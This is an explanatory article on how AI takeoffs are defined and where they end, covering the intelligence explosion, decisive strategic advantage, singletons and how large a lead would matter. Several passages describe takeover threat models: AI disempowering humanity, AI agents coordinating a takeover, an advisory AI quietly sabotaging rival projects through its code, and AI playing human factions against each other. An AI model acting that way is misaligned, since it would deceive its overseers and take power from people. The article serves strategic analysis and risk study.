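# Decisive strategic advantage, the point of no return and other endpoints of AI takeoff defined by consequences

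## What an AI takeoff is and where it can be said to end

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organization RAND, that Bostrom measures a takeoff by the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the range of mental work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

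The length of a takeoff therefore depends on what counts as its start and its end, and researchers agree on neither. Tom Davidson's 2023 study for the funder Open Philanthropy is one of the more detailed attempts to calculate that length, but he knew of no very principled way to choose either point. The end is harder to choose because researchers have no example of anything far beyond human level, whereas they can judge whether a machine has reached human level by comparing it with people.

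An endpoint is the event or condition that someone uses to mark the end of a takeoff. It can be capability-defined, meaning that it is a level of performance on cognitive tasks, or consequence-defined, meaning that it concerns what AI has done, or could do, to the world.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) reprints the passage, in which Good also predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

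Bostrom turned the argument into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. While people do most of the work, optimization power grows only as fast as they can add staff and money. Past a point that Bostrom called crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

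*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses Google to explain crossover. If Google makes its search product 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. If Google's products did nearly everything for the staff, a 10% improvement would make them close to 10% more productive, and the company would have reached crossover.

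Feedback of this kind can also die out, depending on how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes both cases. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the explosion fizzles unless more computing power sustains it. No real system doubles forever, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that frictions usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions will set in for AI research.

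Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines takeoff as the transition from a lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and treats an intelligence explosion as one possible cause. Recursive self-improvement is narrower still, since it means one particular system repeatedly improving itself. A takeoff could be fast and still continue earlier trends, owe little to AI-driven feedback, and leave no developer far ahead of another. If no developer were far ahead, superintelligence would arrive without putting anyone in charge of the world, which is one reason to doubt that reaching a given level of intelligence determines much about who holds power.

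### Where the period begins

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, some much more demanding than others. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work." Some expert surveys have asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the survey definition years before it met the stricter one, and anyone who measured from the earlier date would report a longer takeoff.

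AI's uneven skills make the start of a takeoff even harder to identify. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them. In line with that expectation, their examples of work by current AI include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, but they don't consider today's models general enough to count as AGI.

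### Two endpoints stated as capability

The AI Futures Model's definition of superintelligence is the more arithmetical of the two. An AI qualifies when, on virtually every cognitive task, its gap over the best humans is twice the gap that separates those humans from the median professional. To give "twice the gap" a meaning, the group converts ability into standard deviations. One takes the AI's level of ability and finds the percentile *p* that it would occupy in an infinitely large population of the relevant people. The inverse of the normal distribution then turns that percentile into a distance from the median, *s*. The threshold is the point at which

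*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)]

If the best human at some task is one in a million, about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be about 14.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would reach. The group suggests imagining people sampled from parallel Earths. The formula makes the intuition precise, but it doesn't provide a test that anyone could run.

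For a more practical version, the group imagines placing the AI in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, at the level the formula sets. The "median professional" means the median among everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job. Without that adjustment, the bar would shift with the size and competence of each profession.

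Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts, rather than individuals, at virtually all tasks. At a minimum, they picture tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a whole specialized research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The AI must reliably beat such a group and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. It may itself be a collective of millions of copies working in parallel.

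The experts in this comparison have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder to meet, and partly because readers could easily overlook that people would still be needed to put the AI to uses that people find worthwhile.

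It isn't obvious which of these two endpoints would come first. An AI could be far better than the best individual at every remote job and still do worse than a well-run research field on a problem that needs ten years of experiments. Both endpoints describe performance under conditions that nobody will ever arrange, and a system could meet either one inside a locked laboratory, with no effect on anyone outside. Genewein and colleagues also warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they do not assume that it could cure aging or restore the climate.

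### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the 2023 study, distinguishes two kinds of takeoff for this reason. Capability takeoff is the time from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs. Impact takeoff is the time from when AI has a significant impact on the world to when it has a transformative one, comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson counts AI's economic impact as significant when it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, and as transformative when it raises the growth rate roughly tenfold.

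A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Capability could rise quickly while impact grows slowly if regulation and safety concerns keep very advanced AI out of the economy at first and then ease gradually over many decades. Impact can also grow faster than capability if more advanced systems spread with less delay. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds the economic impact of AI near zero, and output looks normal, until a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, suddenly disempowers humanity by force.

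Physical limits can also hold back impact. In Davidson's growth model, infinite cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stayed as they were, because thinking can't replace the materials for a house. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase output by much less than a factor of two. Long delays are possible too. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though they don't assume that AI will repeat the pattern. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

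Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff and harder to forecast. The study mostly measures capability, and its endpoint is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson adds that AI able to permanently disempower humanity would very likely exist by then. Much of the interest in this endpoint comes from that possibility.

### Endpoints stated as consequences

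A consequence-defined endpoint puts the effect on the world into the definition. Strategists often prefer such endpoints because they bear more directly on what people can still do. Four of them recur in writing about AI strategy:

- A decisive strategic advantage is a position of superiority sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination.
- The point of no return is the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.
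- Full automation of cognitive labor is the condition in which AI can do, or does, all the mental work that people now do; sources differ on which.
- Self-sufficient AI consists of AI systems with physical infrastructure that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

Five questions help to tell endpoints apart: whose power the endpoint concerns, whether it means an ability or the use of that ability, whether it is defined relative to rivals, whether anyone can reverse it, and when anyone would know that it had arrived.

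The capability definitions leave out power. A decisive strategic advantage belongs to a particular state, company or AI system. The point of no return concerns what people in general have lost, so it could pass without a single winner, for instance if many AI systems gained influence together.

Several definitions raise the question of whether an endpoint is reached when a capability exists or when it is used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes society. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage has the means to dominate the world but might never try. Full automation is harder to place because the term can mean either that AI could do every office job or that it does them all, and these two points may be decades apart.

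Some endpoints of takeoff are fixed levels of capability and others are relative to what the rest of the world can do, a difference that is easy to miss in Bostrom's diagram of takeoff. The diagram has lines for the human level, the level of all human civilization and "strong superintelligence," and the first two refer to people as they were in 2014. Crossover, however, depends on how much the rest of the world is contributing at the time. If people became more capable, crossover would move up while the line for strong superintelligence stayed where it was, and an AI could in principle pass strong superintelligence first. A decisive strategic advantage is entirely relative, since the same AI might give its owner control of a world with no comparable system but very little power in a world with five of them.

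A leader who waits may also lose its advantage as a rival catches up. Companies could in principle take work back from AI and hire people again, though this would get harder as human skills faded. The point of no return allows much less room for recovery, but people might still have some ability to reduce the risk, since the term refers to losing most of that ability.

Davidson warns that economic signs of a takeoff may appear only long after developers have built dangerous capabilities. Tests inside a laboratory give earlier notice, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that such tests can show whether a system has the broad, real-world capabilities that cause the most concern. The point of no return may be recognizable only in hindsight. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not be sure it has one without trying to use it.

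## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI project has one when it has "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete ..." The definition doesn't require a particular level of intelligence, so a project could qualify with fairly weak AI if everyone else were even weaker.

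Bostrom asks whether any project will get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage and, separately, whether it would use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton.

### From the advantage to a singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

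The agency could be a government, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but Bostrom's examples also include a superintelligent machine and a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. All of them could solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid an arms race. A singleton could leave most decisions to its inhabitants, and a superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in their daily lives. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

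In Bostrom's account, a project with a decisive strategic advantage can use it to form a singleton by disabling its competitors, which leaves nobody who could overtake it. The advantage itself may be temporary, and control becomes permanent only because the project acts before the advantage runs out.

A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. A project might have the advantage and not use it. A singleton might also form without any dominant project, because states agreed to create one or because all cultures came to hold the same values.

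### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organization might not use a decisive strategic advantage. One is that people seldom stake everything they have on a fair bet. A person will not usually bet all their savings on an even chance of doubling them, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. An AI, however, might value every extra dollar or acre equally. It would then be indifferent to both bets, because the average result of each is what the gambler started with, and it would accept either at slightly better odds.

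People also follow moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and they often settle for a good enough result. They know that revolutions tend to disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might have no such rules and might see more clearly how an attempt would turn out.

Conspirators, unlike an AI that acts as a single agent, also have to worry about each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could later shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could do the same to the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

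The last reason is that a power with a larger advantage can use it with less harm. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no injuries and almost no damage. Such a country would find a first strike much more tempting than the United States did in the 1940s. He concludes from all these reasons that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than earlier powers were.

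Joe Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that any attempt to take over has some probability of success. There may be no particular moment when an AI gets a decisive strategic advantage, only a series of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tries. Anyone who wants to use the advantage to mark the end of a takeoff would have to choose a threshold probability, because the definition doesn't include one.

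### Three later definitions

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, 2026) is about how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI. It uses a definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. Under this definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it is able "to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and can keep that position indefinitely.

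Coates's definition requires the advantage to be broad, since military superiority alone might not be enough, and to be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also describes a "durable advantage," a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even increase. The permanence requirement is hard to apply consistently. Patell and Guest themselves write that rivals might expect an American decisive strategic advantage to be only temporary, which makes sense under Bostrom's definition but is close to a contradiction under Coates's. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI probably wouldn't yield such an advantage, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level.

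In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale wants a definition that can be applied to particular weapons and strategies. To have a decisive strategic advantage, an actor must have "the unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing to develop its own. This definition drops explicit mention of world domination. Pimpale reasons that several projects will probably advance together, and that an actor who can permanently halt its rivals' progress and attacks will eventually dominate.

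Including political will is more contentious. Pimpale argues that a method an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly give it an advantage. That is sensible for forecasting what a particular government will do, but awkward for defining an endpoint, because an election could create or remove the advantage without any change in technology. Pimpale's next essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, uses ability alone and says a state would have the advantage if it could disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

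Rivals have good reason to care about ability even when the holder's intentions are peaceful. Patell and Guest model a state that is restrained today but has some probability *p* of becoming aggressive by the time it can dominate others. A rival can start a preventive war now, at a cost *c*, or wait and risk a much larger loss *V*. Waiting is the better choice only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as the war, any chance above 10% that the state will change its mind makes war the rival's better choice. The state could change its mind because leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

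Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible to threaten other countries' survival. One example is AI that reliably refuses to help design the necessary weapons, although developers can't yet build AI that refuses so reliably. A guarantee that worked completely would remove the advantage under Bostrom's definition, but even a sincere promise of restraint would not, because it would leave the ability intact.

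Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduces a much weaker condition, the "major strategic advantage," which is a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society." Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious harm across the world and kill at least ten million people. The holder doesn't have to be able to win, outlast its enemies or even survive.

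Sotala gives two reasons for the lower threshold. An AI could do enormous damage with only a few crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, even if it were worse than people at much else. It might also act before it was strong enough to take over. If two AI systems could each dominate the world after enough preparation, each would risk the other moving first, and one might attack despite poor odds because it expected them to get worse.

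The weaker condition is useful for thinking about danger, but it makes a poor endpoint for a takeoff because many actors can meet it at the same time. Sotala recognizes that some people already do, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war using ordinary human intelligence.

### Five hard cases

The four definitions give different answers in cases where only some of ability, will, permanence and survival are present. Sotala's term was meant for AI systems, and the table extends it to states.

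| Case | Bostrom | Coates | Pimpale | Sotala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly after 1945 | Possibly | No | Probably not | Yes, once the arsenal was large enough |
| AI that destroys humanity and itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weapon its owner would never use | Yes, if using it would bring domination | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe |
| Treaty coalition with all advanced AI | Yes, if it acts as one agent and could dominate | Only if its control is broad and lasting | Yes, if it can enforce the treaty | Yes, if its AI could cause a catastrophe |
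| Technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 | Then, but not now | Then, if the owner could keep its position; not now | Then, if the owner could and would halt rivals; not now | Probably then; now it depends on defenses |

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union developed its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike.

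It isn't clear that this would have worked. Readers argue about the case in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the guide to this chapter for the online reading group Grace led on Bostrom's book. One suggests that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its few bombs and replaced them quickly while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, had good air defenses, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. That reply is more convincing for 1945 than for later years, when there were more bombs. Under Bostrom's definition, whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage depends entirely on who is right about such a war, even though the United States never fought it.

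The US nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage under Coates's definition, which requires that a state be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters at the United Nations. Stalin expected other countries to outvote the Soviet Union and rejected the plan. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could have secured Soviet agreement. The United States could have prolonged the monopoly by force, but only by winning the same doubtful war.

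Pimpale extends the period of American superiority to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union still lacked the means to deliver its weapons, and sees political will as the obstacle to using that superiority. Senior officers argued for preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of deaths. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers also attribute American restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. The United States may have been able to keep its own monopoly by war but wasn't willing to. It was willing to create an international monopoly by agreement, which it couldn't do alone.

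The case meets Sotala's condition most easily, though perhaps not in 1945. A handful of early atomic bombs would probably not have killed ten million people, but the larger arsenal of the following decade could have.

**An AI that destroys humanity and itself.** Suppose an AI can release a weapon that would kill everyone, but the power grid would then fail and the AI would stop running. It has no way to take control and survive. This AI meets Sotala's condition but none of the others, because nothing would be left to dominate the world, hold any levers of power or continue developing technology.

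An AI that destroys a civilization could still qualify under Bostrom's definition if it had robots to maintain its power supply. A singleton may obliterate a civilization on coming to power, according to *Singleton*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a similar entry on the EA Forum, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could succeed against the holder.

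Some writers use the term more loosely. Carlsmith first describes the advantage as roughly the ability to "kill/disempower all humans," which would include the self-destroying AI. He later describes it as the ability to kill all humans and take over the world, which would exclude that AI. The difference hardly matters for human survival, but it matters for deciding when a takeoff has occurred, because an AI might be able to destroy the world well before it could run it.

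Pimpale's example is a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might accept that result but a democratic country wouldn't, so the weapon could give only the group a decisive strategic advantage. Under Bostrom's definition, both would have the advantage if the survivors could control what was left.

Coates's definition is harder to apply here. The country has an ability, but if everyone knows that it will never release the weapon, it can't use the threat to win a trade dispute or move a border. If it did release the weapon, it would abhor the result. It seems wrong to call this securing its preferred outcomes, so the definition still depends on political will through the word "preferred." A weapon that could disarm rivals without killing anyone would avoid the problem, because its owner might object to very few of its possible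 uses.

The leading countries could agree by treaty to put all their advanced AI into a joint project and punish any country that builds its own. Pimpale calls this a "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory, and thinks it would give the project's collective leadership a decisive strategic advantage without open violence. In this case, "unilateral" in the definition has to apply to the coalition as a whole, not to any of its members.

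Bostrom's definition can also include the coalition, but only if it acts as one. The EA Forum's entry on singletons describes this as behaving "roughly like a coherent agent." A coalition whose members can each veto its decisions, or leave and take the technology with them, is closer to a group of rivals sharing a laboratory. Bostrom also warns that a member might take ideas from a joint project and use them in a secret national one. If every country joined and none could leave, there would be no outsiders to dominate, and the coalition might already be a singleton formed by consent.

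Coates's definition requires even more, because controlling AI doesn't by itself settle every question of war, trade or territory, and a treaty may not last. Whether the coalition meets Sotala's condition depends on what its AI could do, with or without a treaty.

Examining a technology alone can't show whether it confers a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but wouldn't be enough today. A modern army with enough fuel and ammunition might have managed it then, but today it would face other modern armies.

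*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. A very advanced system might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over competitors with today's AI but not over competitors only slightly behind, so how large a lead the owner needs is a separate question.

Sotala's condition is also relative, but to the world's defenses rather than a rival's power. Sotala notes that a biological weapon's danger depends on how well the world can defend against it. However, the figure of ten million deaths is fixed. It would have been around 3% of the world's population in the year 1000 but is little more than 0.1% today.

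### Who holds the advantage

Bostrom distinguishes the people who build an AI from the people who control how it is used. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. Its scientists answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults. The number of people who control a decisive strategic advantage could therefore be much larger or smaller than the number who built the AI.

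If a state holds the advantage, other states are the obvious losers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on how China might react to American superintelligence, describes near-total disempowerment as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. Either outcome would transform international politics, but people in China could fare well or badly, and Americans might or might not keep control of their own government.

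A state and its companies are hard to separate. Patell and Guest focus on the American government even though companies currently seem most motivated and able to develop powerful AI. Governments can buy what companies build, and rivals may assume that a government and its companies are more closely linked than they are. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

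A company that wanted the advantage for itself would first have to deal with its own government. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to Grace's guide and its discussion, thinks an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Secrecy might help, and Pimpale mentions an AI laboratory hiding a drone swarm from the state. But a hidden weapon can't deter anyone or win concessions, so its owner gains from it only by using it. A company might therefore use its advantage very soon after gaining it.

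Widely used AI may not give its developer a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than the rest of humanity while different people and organizations controlled them. The copies would then not be what Grace calls a "strategic unit," and no single person or organization would hold their combined power.

Small groups have the coordination problem that Bostrom describes, and they usually need help. Readers of Grace's guide argue about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Some doubt that the Spaniards had a decisive strategic advantage, since European diseases killed many of their opponents and many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replies that an AI could also win by using human factions against one another.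 Bostrom's phrase "technological and other advantages" seems to include allies, as long as the holder ends up in charge of them.

When an AI system holds the advantage, every human is potentially on the losing side. Carlsmith treats this as the point at which people start to rely on an AI's motives for their safety, because they can no longer rely on its inability to take over. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share a lineage and work toward the same results in the world, and separates four situations:

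- One AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- Several AI agents could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to coordinate.
- Several agents could disempower nearly all humans without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

People could prevent a single AI system from taking over by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. They would probably need other advanced AI systems for this, and those systems might then be able to take over together. Preventing them from communicating would help against a coordinated takeover but not against many separate bids for power. Carlsmith admits that the uncoordinated cases stretch the term "decisive strategic advantage", because the AI agents might be fighting each other and following no common strategy. Bostrom's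 definition wouldn't include these cases unless one agent could prevail, although people might lose their influence even if none did.

It may also be hard to tell whether a company or its AI holds the advantage. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the recommendations of an AI that officially only gives strategic advice. The company grows too powerful for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, but the AI is effectively in control. Outside observers would think the company had a decisive strategic advantage, and its own managers might think so too, unless they tried to overrule the AI.

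## How large a lead would have to be

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage doesn't specify how large a lead a project needs. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival might have almost no extra power, or it might be able to do things that nobody else can resist, depending largely on how fast AI improves during those six months.

### The frontrunner argument

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with how long after the leading project the next one begins its own takeoff. Suppose the second project begins three months after the first. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence for about twelve weeks while its closest rival still has roughly human-level AI. If a takeoff lasts ten years, the two takeoffs overlap for almost the whole period, and the leader may never be far ahead.

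The argument needs five premises to get from that comparison to a decisive strategic advantage:

1. Competing projects begin their takeoffs at different times.
2. A takeoff is short compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one.
3. Rivals can't close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's technology.
4. Nobody stops the leader before it finishes.
5. A project with superintelligence can dominate a world that has only human-level AI.

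If a takeoff lasts minutes to days, which Bostrom calls fast, the premise about timing holds unless two projects start within days of each other. If it lasts decades, the premise almost certainly fails, because serious competitors are unlikely to be decades apart. Takeoffs of months or years are harder to judge because they last about as long as the plausible gaps between projects. The leader may be well into its takeoff when the next project starts, and the outcome depends on how much better the leader's AI is by that time.

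### What six months would be worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate and every project follows the same path, the leader's advantage is

leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A six-month lead puts the leader only 1.4 times ahead if the capability doubles every year, but 64 times ahead if it doubles every month. Theft changes the result a great deal, as the last column shows.

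| Capability doubles every | Rivals are six months behind | Rivals have stolen copies three months old |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times |

Halving the lead replaces the ratio with its square root, so theft takes most from the leader whose AI improves fastest.

These numbers are only illustrative. They depend on treating capability as a single quantity that can double, although AI is much better at some tasks than others. They also depend on thieves getting everything they need and having the chips and skill to use it. Most importantly, they don't show how large a ratio would be decisive. A 64-fold lead in designing software might not be enough to defeat an army, while a twofold lead in finding submarines might matter a great deal.

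Steady doubling also keeps the ratio between the leader and its rivals constant. With monthly doubling, a leader that stays six months ahead stays 64 times ahead. The ratio rises only if growth speeds up or the rivals fall further behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), argues that under faster-than-exponential growth, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same trajectory.

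On a simple curve of this kind, the leader's capability is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the time left before its curve would reach infinity. The leader is then 1 + lead/*r* times as capable as a rival following the same curve. A six-month lead would make it 1.25 times as capable when two years remain, twice as capable when six months remain, and seven times as capable when one month remains. No real project reaches infinite capability, so the final advantage depends on when growth falls below the curve.

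Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays *Situational Awareness* influenced the American debate about an AI race, wrote that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive." In the passage, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, this claim depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The bottom row of the table corresponds to this case. A reader who expects AI to double in capability once a year could accept this reasoning and still think a lead of months would be worth little.

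### Whether a slow takeoff could be enough

Many people who doubt the frontrunner argument expect AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes their view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before disputing it. They expect growth to be continuous, with many projects contributing to it and sharing technology through trade and theft. They think the leader will always have rivals that are only slightly less powerful and can form coalitions against it.

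Kokotajlo replies that a takeoff can be gradual and still be much faster than earlier technological change. If progress runs at ten times its usual speed, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the large advantage that a military with 1990 technology would have had over one with 1970 technology.

In a note added later, Kokotajlo admitted that the argument contained "a big mistake." When research speeds up, a lead of years may shrink to weeks. Suppose a rival is two years behind when AI makes everyone's research ten times faster. The leader's technology is no further ahead than before, but the rival can now reach the leader's current level in about ten weeks instead of two years. Faster progress makes a lead more valuable only if the leader speeds up before its rivals do, or if something else keeps them from catching up.

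Kokotajlo kept a weaker version of the argument. Spying and leaks depend partly on people, so they may not speed up as much as AI research does. He came to think that this would help the leader, but he was unsure whether it would help enough to offset the shrinking lead. He still claimed that a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of technological acceleration.

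Paul Christiano is more skeptical in the discussion of Grace's guide. He agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes. He points out that a project could grow a thousandfold and still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even if it grew ten-thousandfold, it would have a modest share of world output.

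Christiano allows for one shortcut, an abrupt change in what counts as valuable. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if its kind of AI research suddenly became far more important than everything else. If the change were slow or expected, other people would invest in the same thing first. In 2014 he thought such a surprise fairly unlikely, and it seems even less likely now, because governments and investors watch AI developers closely.

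### Theft, copying and close followers

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any developer could get far enough ahead. An advantage may not hold against competitors only slightly behind, so they suggest that the leader might have to be at, for example, capability level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. It would then have to keep extending its lead through many levels while others tried to reduce it.

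Theft is the quickest way to reduce a lead. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at around level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to level four or five. A state that can steal each new model never has to fall far behind if it has the skill to run and improve on the model, and AI may increasingly supply some of that skill.

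Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that America's adversaries can extract what they need from the publicly released models underlying military systems, without breaking into the systems themselves. Rivals used to need years or decades to replicate a discovery, but an article from West Point's Modern War Institute questions whether breakthroughs in American AI laboratories will give the United States a lasting and exclusive military advantage.

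Followers may also have lower costs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it because additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns. More efficient algorithms could weaken this effect, especially if each generation of AI found better algorithms for the next.

The evidence so far suggests that followers can stay close to the leaders. *The three main doctrines* quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it soon posted the model's weights for anyone to download. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China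 AI Competition*, Chris McGuire responded to that claim by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments, but he called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best with public weights. K3 doesn't refute Anthropic's prediction, which concerns cycles still to come, but the leaders had not yet left their competitors far behind.

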